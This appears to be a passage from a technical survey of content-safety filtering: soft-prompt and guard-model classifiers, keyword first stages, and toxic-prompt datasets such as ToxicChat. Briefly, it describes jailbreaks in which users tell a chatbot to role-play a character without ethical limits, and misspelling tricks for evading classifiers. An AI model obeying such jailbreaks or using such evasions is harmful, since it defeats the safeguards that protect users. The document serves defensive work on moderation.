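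The balanced data also overstates the soft prompts' performance, because precision falls when harmful texts are rare. A classifier with 80% precision and 80% recall, close to T5-base's average, on a half-toxic dataset would have only 4% precision on the invented collection, where 1% of texts are harmful. Mozes and colleagues tested their soft prompts on data with far fewer harmful texts than harmless ones, so an F1 of 0.77 in their table is a better result than 0.77 in He's.

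Training on balanced data causes a related problem, because the model learns to expect harm half the time. If its scores are accurate for balanced data, the real odds that a text is harmful are

s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

where s is the score and π is the prevalence in the data being filtered. The odds are even when s = 1 − π. At 1% prevalence, a text therefore needs a score of 0.99 before it is as likely to be harmful as not, and a threshold of 0.5 would let in a flood of false alarms. A soft prompt trained on 80 examples is unlikely to give scores this exact, so a developer should use the formula as a warning and set the threshold on labelled texts with the real mix.

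He and colleagues also tested whether a soft prompt trained on one dataset works on another. For T5-base, 17 of the 20 combinations of training and test datasets scored below 0.667, the score for flagging everything. A soft prompt trained on posts from Twitter and Gab scored 0.373 on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, while one trained on HateCheck itself scored 0.841. The datasets define toxicity differently, and a soft prompt learns the definition implied by its training examples. The soft prompt that transferred best was trained on a dataset covering many kinds of abuse, from insults to violence.

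Retraining for a new definition needs fewer examples than these datasets contain. T5-base averaged 0.76 when trained on 500 examples from each of four datasets, and 0.80 when trained on all the available examples, which numbered more than 90,000 for one dataset.

He and colleagues also report that prompt tuning was more accurate than fine-tuning, reaching 71.2% after 6 minutes, while fine-tuning reached 61.9% within 100 minutes. The comparison used one small model and one test set of 118 posts, so the difference is 11 posts.

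### Training a soft prompt to follow a keyword stage

None of the sources consulted describes a filter that runs a keyword search and then passes the results to a soft-prompt classifier. The closest design is in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, which a larger reasoning model then reviews. Neither stage uses a keyword list or a soft prompt.

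A developer who wanted to combine keyword search with a soft prompt would have to choose the training examples differently from Mozes and He. Suppose the harmful examples contain words such as "bomb" and the harmless ones are recipes and homework questions. A soft prompt could then separate the two groups perfectly by recognising alarming words. But after a keyword stage, every text the classifier receives contains such a word, so it would flag nearly all of them and the filter would do no better than the keywords alone.

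Classifiers do learn shortcuts of this kind. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on about 29,000 labelled prompts, then tested them on 15,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. The trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of these, depending on the method. An 8-billion-parameter model with a written prompt and no additional training flagged 2–3%. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, the trained models had scored about as well as the larger model or better, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. None of the trained models used soft prompts, and a soft prompt on a large frozen model may be less prone to the problem. But the experiment shows how often a classifier can flag harmless texts when its training set has too few that look alarming. The training set was also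 skewed towards unsafe prompts, which made up 59% of it.

Drawing the training examples at random from the escalated texts solves this problem and also makes harmful examples easier to find. In the invented collection, the keyword stage passes on 58,500 prompts, of which 9,000 are harmful. Finding 40 harmful examples would therefore mean reading about 260 escalated prompts, instead of 4,000 drawn at random from the whole collection. The other 220 would be harmless prompts that contain a listed word, which is the kind of harmless example the classifier needs.

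If the developer labels 520 prompts and splits them at random, each half should hold about 40 harmful and 220 harmless ones. One half can supply the training set. The developer can use the other half, which keeps the real mix of escalated texts, to set the threshold. By the formula above, the threshold should be nearer 0.85 than 0.5 after balanced training. 80 examples cannot cover a blocklist of several thousand terms, like the one in Deep Ignorance, so it would help to find the terms that cause the most escalations and include harmless uses of them in the examples.

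A classifier trained this way would still miss harmful text that the keyword search had missed. He et al. took 100 toxic posts and disguised the offensive words by repeating letters or putting spaces between them. T5-small with a soft prompt caught 98 of the posts before the changes and 97 after. All the posts were toxic, so the test can't show whether the classifier flags too much, but it suggests that misspelling is not an easy way to evade it. This resistance would help little after a simple keyword search, because many of the disguised posts would never reach the classifier.

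### When one person writes the examples

One person can produce a dataset of 80 examples in an afternoon, and the classifier will then learn that person's idea of harm. Mozes and colleagues warn that such datasets may introduce more unintended bias, since fewer people review the policy behind them, but add that a small dataset is also easier to review and correct. They did not test either point and leave both for further work.

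The reply is right about wrong labels. Two colleagues could each label 80 texts in an hour or two and discuss every disagreement, which would be impractical with 24,000. This is worthwhile because one wrong label in 80 matters far more than one in 24,000. He and colleagues examined 20 errors by one of their classifiers on election tweets and judged that in half of them the label was wrong and the classifier was right.

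Missing examples are harder to notice. If the writer never thought to include harmless posts in which gay people use a slur about themselves, reviewers can read all 80 examples and find nothing wrong. Reviewers from the writer's team are likely to overlook the same cases. This matters more for a soft prompt than for a written one, because a reader of a written prompt can at least see that the rules don't cover the subject. Drawing the examples from real escalated texts would help, since the mix would depend less on one person's imagination.

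Mozes and colleagues' own small dataset depended heavily on one expert, who wrote all 150 questions and answers, sometimes starting from a language model's draft, and then labelled them together with two others. The three agreed well on whether an answer was neutral (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79) but less well on whether it was well explained (0.59). Training a classifier on the majority's labels ignores this difference in agreement.

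### Soft prompts and low-rank fine-tuning

The usual way to adapt a large model cheaply is now low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the model's original weights fixed, like prompt tuning, but adds a small trainable correction to some of its weight matrices:

W′ = W + c × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. LoRA might give B 16 columns and A 16 rows, which makes 131,072 numbers to train. The scaling factor c is fixed. After training, the developer can merge the correction into W so that it adds no computation when the model runs. A soft prompt acts only through the input, whereas LoRA can change how the model processes text at every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates LoRA as standard and prompt tuning as niche and weaker on complex tasks.

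The largest recent comparison seems to confirm this. In *PEFT-Bench*, Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025) adapted Llama 3 8B to 27 datasets covering language, mathematics and programming. LoRA averaged 80.1 and prompt tuning averaged 50.0. On some datasets, the related soft-prompt methods they tried gave the same answer to every question and scored zero.

However, the test was probably unfair to soft prompts. The untrained model's scores on the same datasets average about 57, so prompt tuning seems to have made it slightly worse. Belanec and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for every method. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the numbers being trained. Mozes and colleagues had used 0.1 for their soft prompts, two thousand times as much, and He and colleagues 0.3. The vectors may hardly have moved from their random starting points at such a low rate.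 Belanec and colleagues acknowledge that soft prompts would probably have needed settings tuned for each dataset. That is a disadvantage for someone with 80 examples, because tuning the settings also takes labelled data.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. Phones have little room for a guard model beside the chatbot, so the Qualcomm researchers trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors to make the chatbot behave as if a guard model were checking its replies. On a set of harmful requests, the share of safe replies rose by about 20% for two of the models, with less than 1% more memory and less than 10% more computation. LoRA did worse at all seven learning rates they tried, sometimes by more than 20 points. However, one model's score on school mathematics fell from 52.5% to 48.5% with the soft prompt.

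This comparison may have been unfair to LoRA. Alfarra and colleagues limited it to as many trainable parameters as the soft prompt had, while Belanec and colleagues gave it 36 times as many. The lowest learning rate Alfarra and colleagues tried was also three times the one at which Alderete and colleagues trained LoRA. In Alderete's tests, on a different kind of model, LoRA did best at a quarter of that rate, and at five times the rate its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 68.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning beat LoRA by two points in those tests at the usual rates, but the lead vanished once the researchers searched for the best rate for each method.

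### Guard models that read a written policy

Developers who have labelled examples can also use LoRA instead of prompt tuning. Newer guard models take a written policy along with the text to be judged, so a developer can start with no examples. The best-known is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025 in two sizes. It reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and the developer can read this reasoning, although OpenAI warns that it may misstate the policy. The developer can change the policy by editing a document instead of relabelling data and training again.

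OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 of 82.9% for both models on the OpenAI moderation texts on which Mendu's prompt scored 0.80. OpenAI had written both the policies and the labels, which probably raised the scores. On a harder test, which counted a text as correct only if the model got all of several policies right, the larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much more capable general model at the time.

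OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than this approach, and that reasoning about every text is slow and expensive. Developers have since tried to reduce the time and expense by making models reason less. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard model that accepts a custom policy and lets the developer switch reasoning off. *AdaGuard* (2026) adds a mode in which the model predicts how hard each policy will be to apply and reasons only about the hard ones.

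*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) drops reasoning altogether. Its 395-million-parameter classifier, trained only on labels, matched much larger reasoning guards at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Alderete's small trained models also looked good until they were tested on harmless prompts with alarming content, which supports that explanation.

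A model that accepts a written policy may also fail to follow it well. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to two guard models and to the general models they were built from. On random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.24, while the general model it was built from had 0.44. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to work with different policies, had 0.13, while its general model had 0.35. Shieldstral flagged 34% of the posts, though only 2.7% were harmful. The results don't measure how well OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard performs, because the posts included images, which it cannot process. They suggest trying an ordinary model with a good written policy before a specialised guard.

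Prompt tuning still has one advantage, which is that its shorter prompts take less compute to process. Ten vectors take up as much of the model's input as ten tokens, while Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and Meta's is 26,000. The speedup may be small in practice. Majumdar and colleagues found that an open-weight model checked 49 posts a minute with Bluesky's full policy and 61 with only short definitions of each harm, though Meta's policy would presumably slow it down more.

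Prompt tuning therefore still suits a developer who runs one large model for many policies, has at least a few hundred labelled texts for each, and finds that people recognise the harm more reliably than they can describe it. It also suits Alfarra's phones, which have too little memory for a second model. None of these experiments compares a soft prompt with a written policy on the same current model. A developer could run a first test with the 520 labelled texts described above by tuning a soft prompt and revising a written prompt on one half, then scoring both on the other.

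## Collecting toxic prompts from chat logs: how the first stage shapes the dataset

Developers need labelled harmful texts to tune a prompt, train a guard model or test either one, and random sampling finds few of them. Researchers who build such datasets therefore often start, as filters do, with a first stage that takes little compute, but they keep the texts it flags instead of removing them. A harmful page that a filter misses stays in the training data, whereas a harmful prompt that a collector's first stage misses never enters the dataset. Classifiers then can't learn from that prompt, and tests built from the dataset don't penalize them for missing similar ones.

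### ToxicChat

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected about 10,000 prompts for *ToxicChat* that people typed into an online demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Most earlier datasets of toxic text came from social media, where people state their views directly. Chatbot users instead ask questions and give instructions, and a toxic request may contain no offensive words. Lin and colleagues give the example of a polite request to rank races by IQ.

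Four of the researchers first labelled a random trial set of 720 prompts. They found 7.2% toxic and agreed on 96% of the labels. Chance alone would produce high agreement, because two people who each called a random 7.2% of prompts toxic would agree on 87% of them. If the 96% refers to pairs of labellers, Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71, slightly below the 0.77 that Microsoft's experts reached.

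The researchers then compared their labels with scores from Perspective API, the ready-made toxicity scorer that Mendu and colleagues also tested. No threshold cleanly separated toxic from harmless prompts, but prompts with very low scores were almost always harmless. About 61% of the trial prompts scored below 0.037, including only 1 of 48 toxic ones. Lin and colleagues therefore decided to label every prompt below that score as harmless without reading it.

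The first stage labelled 4,668 of the 7,599 prompts in the initial round of collection, leaving 2,931 for people to read. The researchers later labelled another 2,756 by hand to enlarge the test set. After removing unsuitable prompts, they had a dataset of 10,166, of which 7.1% were toxic.

Unlike the Deep Ignorance and Microsoft filters, the trial has human labels for texts that the first stage would discard. The first stage caught 47 of the 48 toxic prompts, a recall of 98%, but the sample is small and the 95% interval extends down to about 89%. At the trial's rate, the 4,668 unread prompts would include about 11 toxic ones, but there could be as many as 60. The true miss rate is probably somewhat higher than the trial's because the researchers chose the threshold on the same 720 prompts.

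During the trial, Lin and colleagues also noticed prompts that hid a toxic request in harmless-looking text to get past the chatbot's refusals, typically by telling it to play a character with no ethical restrictions. They gave these jailbreaks a separate label. Jailbreaks make up 1.75% of the dataset, or about a quarter of the toxic prompts, so the trial probably contained only about a dozen. Even if the first stage had caught all twelve, it could still miss up to 22% of jailbreaks in general.

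### A poor classifier can be a good first stage

Lin and colleagues split the dataset into halves for training and testing, and ran four existing detectors on the test half.

| Detector | Recall | Jailbreaks flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 60.5% | 6.3% | 11.6% |
| ToxDectRoBERTa | 22.4% | 8.1% | 75.9% | 34.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 11.7% | 10.5% | 84.3% | 20.6% |
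| Perspective API | 2.7% | 1.2% | 90.9% | 5.3% |

HateBERT, which other researchers had trained on posts from banned Reddit communities, found most of the toxic prompts only because it flagged most prompts, toxic or not. Given that 7% of prompts were toxic, its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 87% of all prompts.

At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective found fewer than 3% of the toxic prompts. At a threshold of 0.037, it had caught about 98% in the trial. Perspective was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia, so it scores chatbot prompts far too low, but it still tends to score toxic prompts higher than harmless ones. That ordering is enough for a first stage if the threshold is set using labelled examples from the data being filtered.

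The choice of training data made a large difference. Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model, separately on ToxicChat and on each of six older datasets. It reached an F1 of 72.1% with ToxicChat's training half and at most 51.6% with any of the others.

Recent guard models also score higher on ToxicChat when they are trained on its data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports F1 scores on ToxicChat of 51.3% for Meta's Llama Guard 4, 68.9% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 75.6% for NemoGuard. HaloGuard's 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.5%, but its training data drew on ToxicChat's training half. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) measures this advantage by training one guard model, LR-Guard, separately on three datasets. LR-Guard scored 83.7% on ToxicChat after training on ToxicChat, and 69% to 70% after training on either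 of the others. T5-Large, an older and much smaller model, reached 82.2% with ToxicChat's training data.

Wrong labels may be one reason for the slow progress. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' errors on English benchmarks and concluded that the label was wrong in about half of them. Most of these were harmless prompts labelled harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". But the developers judged the labels by their own policy and reviewed only apparent errors, so their corrections could hardly lower their models' scores.

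A good score on ToxicChat also does not show that a model can handle the texts a keyword stage would send it. Piano, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *REMEDy*, tested WildGuard, which had an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat, on harmless prompts that look dangerous. It wrongly flagged 71% of them, and Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly flagged 85%. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma on prompts in which they had marked harmful phrases and harmless phrases that look harmful, such as "kill the lights". After that, it wrongly flagged only 25%, and its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.68 to 0.78.

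### Learning a keyword list from labelled prompts

A collector who already has some labelled prompts can use them to choose search terms. *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves* built its 550-word list this way. The researchers split the prompts into words and dropped common ones such as "the", along with hand-picked everyday words such as "house" and "dog". They then scored the remaining words by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in some texts but rare in the collection as a whole. Finally, they kept the words with the most mutual information.

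Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here W is whether a prompt contains a given word, H is whether it is harmful, and the sum covers the four combinations of the two:

I(W; H) = Σ p(w, h) × log₂ [ p(w, h) / (p(w) × p(h)) ]

If the word appears at the same rate in harmful and harmless prompts, p(w, h) equals p(w) × p(h) in every combination, so each logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If half the prompts are harmful, the total reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the word appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one.

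Suppose a developer has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and "bomb" appears in 20 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Then 10% of all prompts are harmful and contain the word, 1% are harmless and contain it, 40% are harmful without it, and 49% are harmless without it. The word appears in 11% of prompts overall, so

I = 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.055) + 0.01 log₂(0.01/0.055) + 0.40 log₂(0.40/0.445) + 0.49 log₂(0.49/0.445) ≈ 0.068 bits

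The same calculation for three other invented words brings out two weaknesses of the measure.

| Word | Harmful prompts containing it | Harmless prompts containing it | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| bomb | 20 | 2 | 0.068 |
| recipe | 2 | 20 | 0.068 |
| ricin | 3 | 0 | 0.015 |
| explain | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Mutual information scores a word by how much its presence or absence helps predict whether a prompt is harmful, so "recipe", a sign of a harmless prompt, scores as high as "bomb". The developer therefore has to check that a word indicates harm before adding it to a blocklist. "Ricin", a poison, scores less than a quarter as much as "bomb" because it appears in so few prompts, although every prompt containing it is harmful. O'Brien and colleagues' test, which uses the share of a term's occurrences that are in hazardous papers, would rank "ricin" first. Mutual information suits a short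 list that has to cover common harms, while the share test is better for rare technical terms.

Scoring words one at a time also puts redundant words on the list. If "bomb" and "detonator" always appear in the same prompts, both score well, but the second matches nothing new. Repeatedly adding the word that matches the most harmful prompts not already matched by the list would avoid this.

A scoring rule cannot find keywords for harmful prompts that are missing from the labelled set. If an earlier keyword search supplied the labelled prompts, the learned list will mostly repeat that search's terms. The system also flags strings that resemble encoded text, which keywords cannot catch. But its pattern for hexadecimal code matches any eight digits in a row, including a date written as 20230412.

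### Two thresholds instead of one

Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data. Its first stage can reject texts as well as accept them. A small classifier called Detoxify scores each text for six kinds of toxicity, and CuratorKIT uses the highest score. By default, it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those that score above 0.5. The user can have an LLM judge decide the cases in between.

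CuratorKIT and a keyword stage both leave harmful texts in place if the first stage doesn't flag them. The polite request for a racial IQ ranking might well pass either one. After a keyword stage, the LLM checks every flagged text and can clear the harmless ones. In CuratorKIT, the LLM checks only texts that score between the thresholds, so a hospital record that quotes a patient's abuse and scores 0.6 is rejected without an LLM check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal and social science texts. That reduces the number of texts that go to the LLM, but the record that scored 0.6 would still be rejected.

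CuratorKIT saves every rejected text in a file with the reason for rejecting it, so someone can check the rejections for mistakes. Wrongly accepted texts are much harder to find because they are mixed in with the correctly accepted ones.

When harm is rare, almost all of the reduction in manual labelling comes from the lower threshold. In ToxicChat, about 61% of the prompts scored below 0.037 on Perspective and were labelled without human review. Judging by Perspective's precision and recall on the test half, an upper threshold of 0.7 would have automatically labelled only about 21 prompts in 10,000, two of them wrongly. That would have saved the labellers a few minutes and added a few wrong labels to the dataset. An upper threshold makes more sense when a large share of the texts are blatantly toxic.

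### The keyword-gathered Twitter sets

Hate speech research has the longest record of how keyword searches affect a dataset. Only a small share of tweets are hateful, so many researchers searched for words likely to appear in hateful tweets and labelled the results. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) describes how Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy built one of the most widely used datasets. They collected 130,000 tweets containing at least one of seventeen terms and labelled almost 17,000 as racist, sexist or neither.

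Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, trained a simple classifier on that dataset that reached an F1 of 80.5%, averaged over abusive and harmless tweets. The score was suspiciously high, because fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an abusive word. The classifier had relied on topic instead. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so it treated "football" and "commentator" as signs of abuse.

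The researchers then ran the classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so its precision was no higher than about 7%. A test set drawn from the original collection could not have exposed the problem, because it would have contained the same football tweets.

The search also returned tweets from very few authors. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising the writing style of those three accounts.

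Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored between 53% and 62% on five other datasets, while classifiers trained on two datasets that began with random samples scored about 85% on each other's data. Deleting the search terms is not enough to fix a dataset collected by keyword. When the researchers removed all seventeen terms from the tweets, F1 fell only to 76.3%, so most of the inflated score must have come from other words or from the tweeters' writing styles.

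These comparisons mix the effect of sampling with the effect of the source, since the datasets come from Twitter, Facebook, Wikipedia and other sites. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separated the two by drawing random and topic-keyword samples from the same collection. On Wikipedia discussions, F1 for abusive posts was 66% with random sampling and 52% with topic keywords. On comments from news sites, it was 34% and 29%. The source therefore mattered more than the sampling method, though sampling made a difference within each source.

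Their topic words also did little to find abuse. The share of abusive posts fell from 9.5% to 6.2% on Wikipedia and rose from 8.1% to 9.3% on the news comments. Both collections may already have contained extra abuse, which would make further gains harder. Even so, a collector should check that a keyword list finds more harm than random sampling before accepting the bias it introduces.

### Explicit and implicit harm

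Searching for slurs finds explicit abuse but misses insults that rely on stereotypes, such as a man's remark that he has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) adds that merely offensive language is more likely than abuse to contain slurs, so the search also adds a lot of harmless swearing to the sample. The paper recommends against starting from slurs unless the collector also includes enough implicit abuse.

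A list of topics can have the opposite effect and overrepresent implicit abuse. In the three datasets that Wiegand and colleagues describe as having biased samples, between 33% and 51% of the abusive posts contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 65% to 77% in the three that began with random samples. Searching for "feminism" or "Islam" finds a lot of implicit abuse, but only about those topics. Keyword sampling therefore overstates whatever kind of harm tends to accompany the listed words, which is not always explicit harm.

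### Keyword samples against random samples

*NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro et al., 2024) provides the most direct measurement of what keywords miss. The researchers collected 2.2 billion tweets from Nigerian accounts and labelled samples chosen in four ways. For the keyword sample, they used 89 words associated with hate and 45 names for frequently targeted groups.

| Sample | Tweets labelled | Share hateful | Hateful tweets with none of the keywords |
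|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1,607 | 33% | 7.5% |
| Active learning | 2,405 | 25% | 72.5% |
| Highest-scored by ten models | 1,965 | 50% | 70.8% |
| Random | 29,999 | 0.16% | 93.8% |

Only three of the roughly 48 hateful tweets in the random sample included a keyword, so this list would have a recall of about 6% as the first stage of a filter (95% interval: about 1% to 17%). Some of the other 45 tweets may be explicitly hateful in words that the researchers didn't list, so the share of hate that is implicit could be lower than 94%. A longer list might do much better. Wiegand's general lexicon matched 76% of the abusive posts in a nearly random set of English tweets, though that set counted abuse of all kinds.

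Classifiers also scored much higher on samples enriched with hateful tweets than on random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. Their best results were 83% to 90% on the enriched samples and 34% on the random sample.

Biased sampling explains only part of the gap, because precision also falls as harmful prompts become rarer. Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate would separate the two causes.

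Comparing classifiers on the same random tweets removes the effect of prevalence. A model trained on Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen had an average precision of 62% on tweets from its own dataset and 3.3% on the random sample. One trained on tweets about a protest movement and an election fell from 70.5% to 1.9%. Several models trained on NaijaHate's broader samples scored between 22% and 30% on the random sample. The models also differ in other ways, but a narrow choice of topics probably explains much of the gap.

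The problem extends beyond Nigeria. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) labelled 240,000 random tweets from one day, covering eight languages and four countries. Average precision was 9.4% on these tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's test cases. Prevalence again accounts for part of the difference, as only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Another cause was offensive tweets that attacked no group, which made up about a third of the 50 highest-scored tweets in each sample. The language models tested were small ones from 2024, so current models may do better.

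### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to label a random sample and use it only for testing. The rarer the harmful content, the more labelling this takes. Lin and colleagues read about 14 trial prompts for each toxic one. Tonneau and colleagues read about 625 random Nigerian tweets for each hateful one, and three people labelled every tweet, so finding each hateful tweet took almost 1,900 labels.

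Weighting can reduce this cost. The collector samples flagged texts more heavily than unflagged ones, then weights each text by one divided by its chance of selection. In the invented collection, the keywords flag 58,500 prompts and leave 941,500. If the collector labels 1,000 from each group, every flagged prompt in the sample stands for 58.5 prompts and every unflagged one for 941.5. The sample should contain about 154 harmful flagged prompts and one harmful unflagged prompt, which gives an estimate of

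154 × 58.5 + 1 × 941.5 ≈ 9,950 harmful prompts

The true number is 10,000. Without weights, the sample would suggest that almost 8% of prompts are harmful, when the real share is 1%.

The drawback is that the estimate depends heavily on the one unflagged prompt. The keywords' estimated recall would be 100% if the sample contained no such prompts and 76% if it contained three. Weighting also requires every text to have some chance of selection, so it cannot correct a dataset gathered only by keyword, which excludes all texts without a listed word.

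A third remedy is to pool the results of several search methods, so that one method can find what another misses. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) borrows this technique from search engine testing and uses it instead of keyword search or purely random sampling. For NaijaHate's pooled sample, ten models each scored 100 million tweets, and the researchers labelled 200 high-scoring tweets from each model. Half of the labelled tweets were hateful, and most of the hateful ones contained none of the keywords.

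Running ten models over 100 million tweets takes far more computation than a keyword search. The pool also leaves out anything that all ten models miss, and they probably miss some of the same content because they were trained on the same labelled tweets. One model, DeBERTaV3, had an average precision of 85% on the pooled sample and 30% on the random one. A pool is therefore useful for collecting varied examples, but it is a poor substitute for a random test set.

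Active learning makes better use of a keyword list by treating it as a starting point. Tonneau and colleagues trained a classifier on the keyword sample, used it to score 100 million tweets, labelled 100 from the top-scoring tenth and trained it again. Repeating this for 25 rounds took more labelling and retraining, but nearly three-quarters of the hateful tweets they found this way contained no keyword. A quarter of all the tweets they labelled in these rounds were hateful, not far below the third in the keyword sample.

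A collector may not need keywords to build a test set for general toxicity in chat logs. At ToxicChat's prevalence, 3,000 random prompts would include about 210 toxic ones. Requests for help with weapons are probably much rarer, and the same sample might contain none. The collector has to search for these, and can use a random sample of the unflagged prompts to set an upper limit on how many the search missed.

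## Keywords and an LLM review in a live service: DeepSeek's risk control system

Lin and colleagues sorted ToxicChat's prompts some time after collecting them from a live chatbot, but a company that runs a chatbot has to judge conversations as they happen. The Chinese company DeepSeek does this with what it calls its risk control system, a keyword stage followed by an LLM classifier. The system is described in the safety report of *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper on the company's R1 reasoning model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added safety details in response to peer reviewers.

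After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of terms common in ethical and safety contexts. If it finds a match, it inserts the message and the chatbot's reply into a prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model. The prompt contains instructions to analyse in detail whether the reply meets a set of safety standards, then give the numbers of any standards it breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system uses this result to decide whether to withdraw the reply.

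V3 returns no graded score, so DeepSeek has no threshold to adjust. To make the filter stricter or more lenient, it has to change the keywords, the prompt's wording, or the rule for which violations lead to a withdrawal. DeepSeek has not published that rule.

### Policy in the review prompt

The prompt lists eleven standards. Many cover familiar harms, such as hatred, pornography, self-harm, hacking, and instructions for making weapons or drugs. Others cover mistakes that only a chatbot would make, such as promising to phone someone or sign a contract on a company's behalf. A disclaimer does not excuse a reply that breaks a standard.

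Several standards concern law or politics. One requires replies to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", without specifying which. Others forbid teaching users to get round network restrictions, glorifying "counter-mainstream culture", and predicting public events that could cause strong negative emotions, such as a stock market crash within six months. A reply explaining how to reach a blocked foreign news site would break the rule on network restrictions, though many operators elsewhere would consider it harmless. The standard against harsh criticism and mockery makes no exception for governments.

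The operator states its policy in the written prompt. DeepSeek recommends that developers who run R1 themselves build a similar filter and write their own standards. They would also have to revise the blocklist. If a developer added a standard on election fraud to the prompt but no election terms to the blocklist, V3 would review few of the replies that broke that standard.

"Local policies" is such a broad standard that what counts as a violation also depends largely on how V3 interprets it. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors, and V3 censored about 13% of them. Refusing to answer a question is different from judging someone else's answer, but V3's training could influence both.

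Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, call this way of enforcing rules "policy-as-prompt" and point out that it makes decisions hard to trace, because a wrong verdict may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. The researchers, who work at Spotify, had GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests under several versions of one policy. Two versions that differed only in punctuation and brevity had almost the same accuracy, 78.9% and 79.0%, but gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. An operator who compares only overall accuracy before and after an edit would miss these differences. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it. DeepSeek's numbered violations also help with tracing decisions, since they at least identify the rule that V3 applied.

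The filter is only one source of political restrictions in DeepSeek's services. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) distinguishes "active" moderation, a layer on top of the model, from "passive" moderation, which developers train into it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) tested R1 with 646 prompts on topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve prompts (1.9%) produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but left all of the prompt's key terms out of its answer. Training therefore probably suppressed more of these answers than the filter did. However, the study used DeepSeek's developer interface, and the public chatbot may apply a stricter filter.

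### The test in Chinese and English

DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a rejection, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. Rejections include the model's own refusals and replies blocked by the risk control system. The table gives the rates without and then with the system.

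| Harm | R1 unsafe | R1 rejected | V3 unsafe | V3 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 19.7% → 9.1% | 3.8% → 17.2% | 20.3% → 8.1% | 2.5% → 16.9% |
| Illegal behaviour | 28.9% → 6.6% | 8.6% → 39.1% | 17.3% → 3.2% | 13.9% → 35.5% |
| Harm to people | 32.5% → 13.0% | 6.0% → 29.0% | 17.5% → 7.0% | 9.5% → 22.5% |
| Ethical issues | 16.9% → 6.9% | 0.6% → 13.1% | 13.1% → 3.1% | 1.9% → 18.1% |
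| All questions | 25.2% → 8.5% | 5.6% → 27.3% | 17.6% → 5.3% | 8.1% → 25.4% |

If the models gave the same answers in both conditions, these rates also give estimates of precision and recall. The system removed about 187 of R1's 282 unsafe answers, a recall of 66%. Rejections rose by about 243, so about 56 of the blocked answers were safe, a precision of 77%. On V3's answers, recall was about 70% and precision 71%.

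The system did best on illegal behaviour, where it removed 77% of R1's unsafe answers, compared with 54% for discrimination. The keywords may account for the difference, because questions about drugs or gambling tend to contain distinctive words, while questions that invite prejudice can use everyday language. But V3's review may also have been more lenient on discrimination, and DeepSeek did not test the two stages separately.

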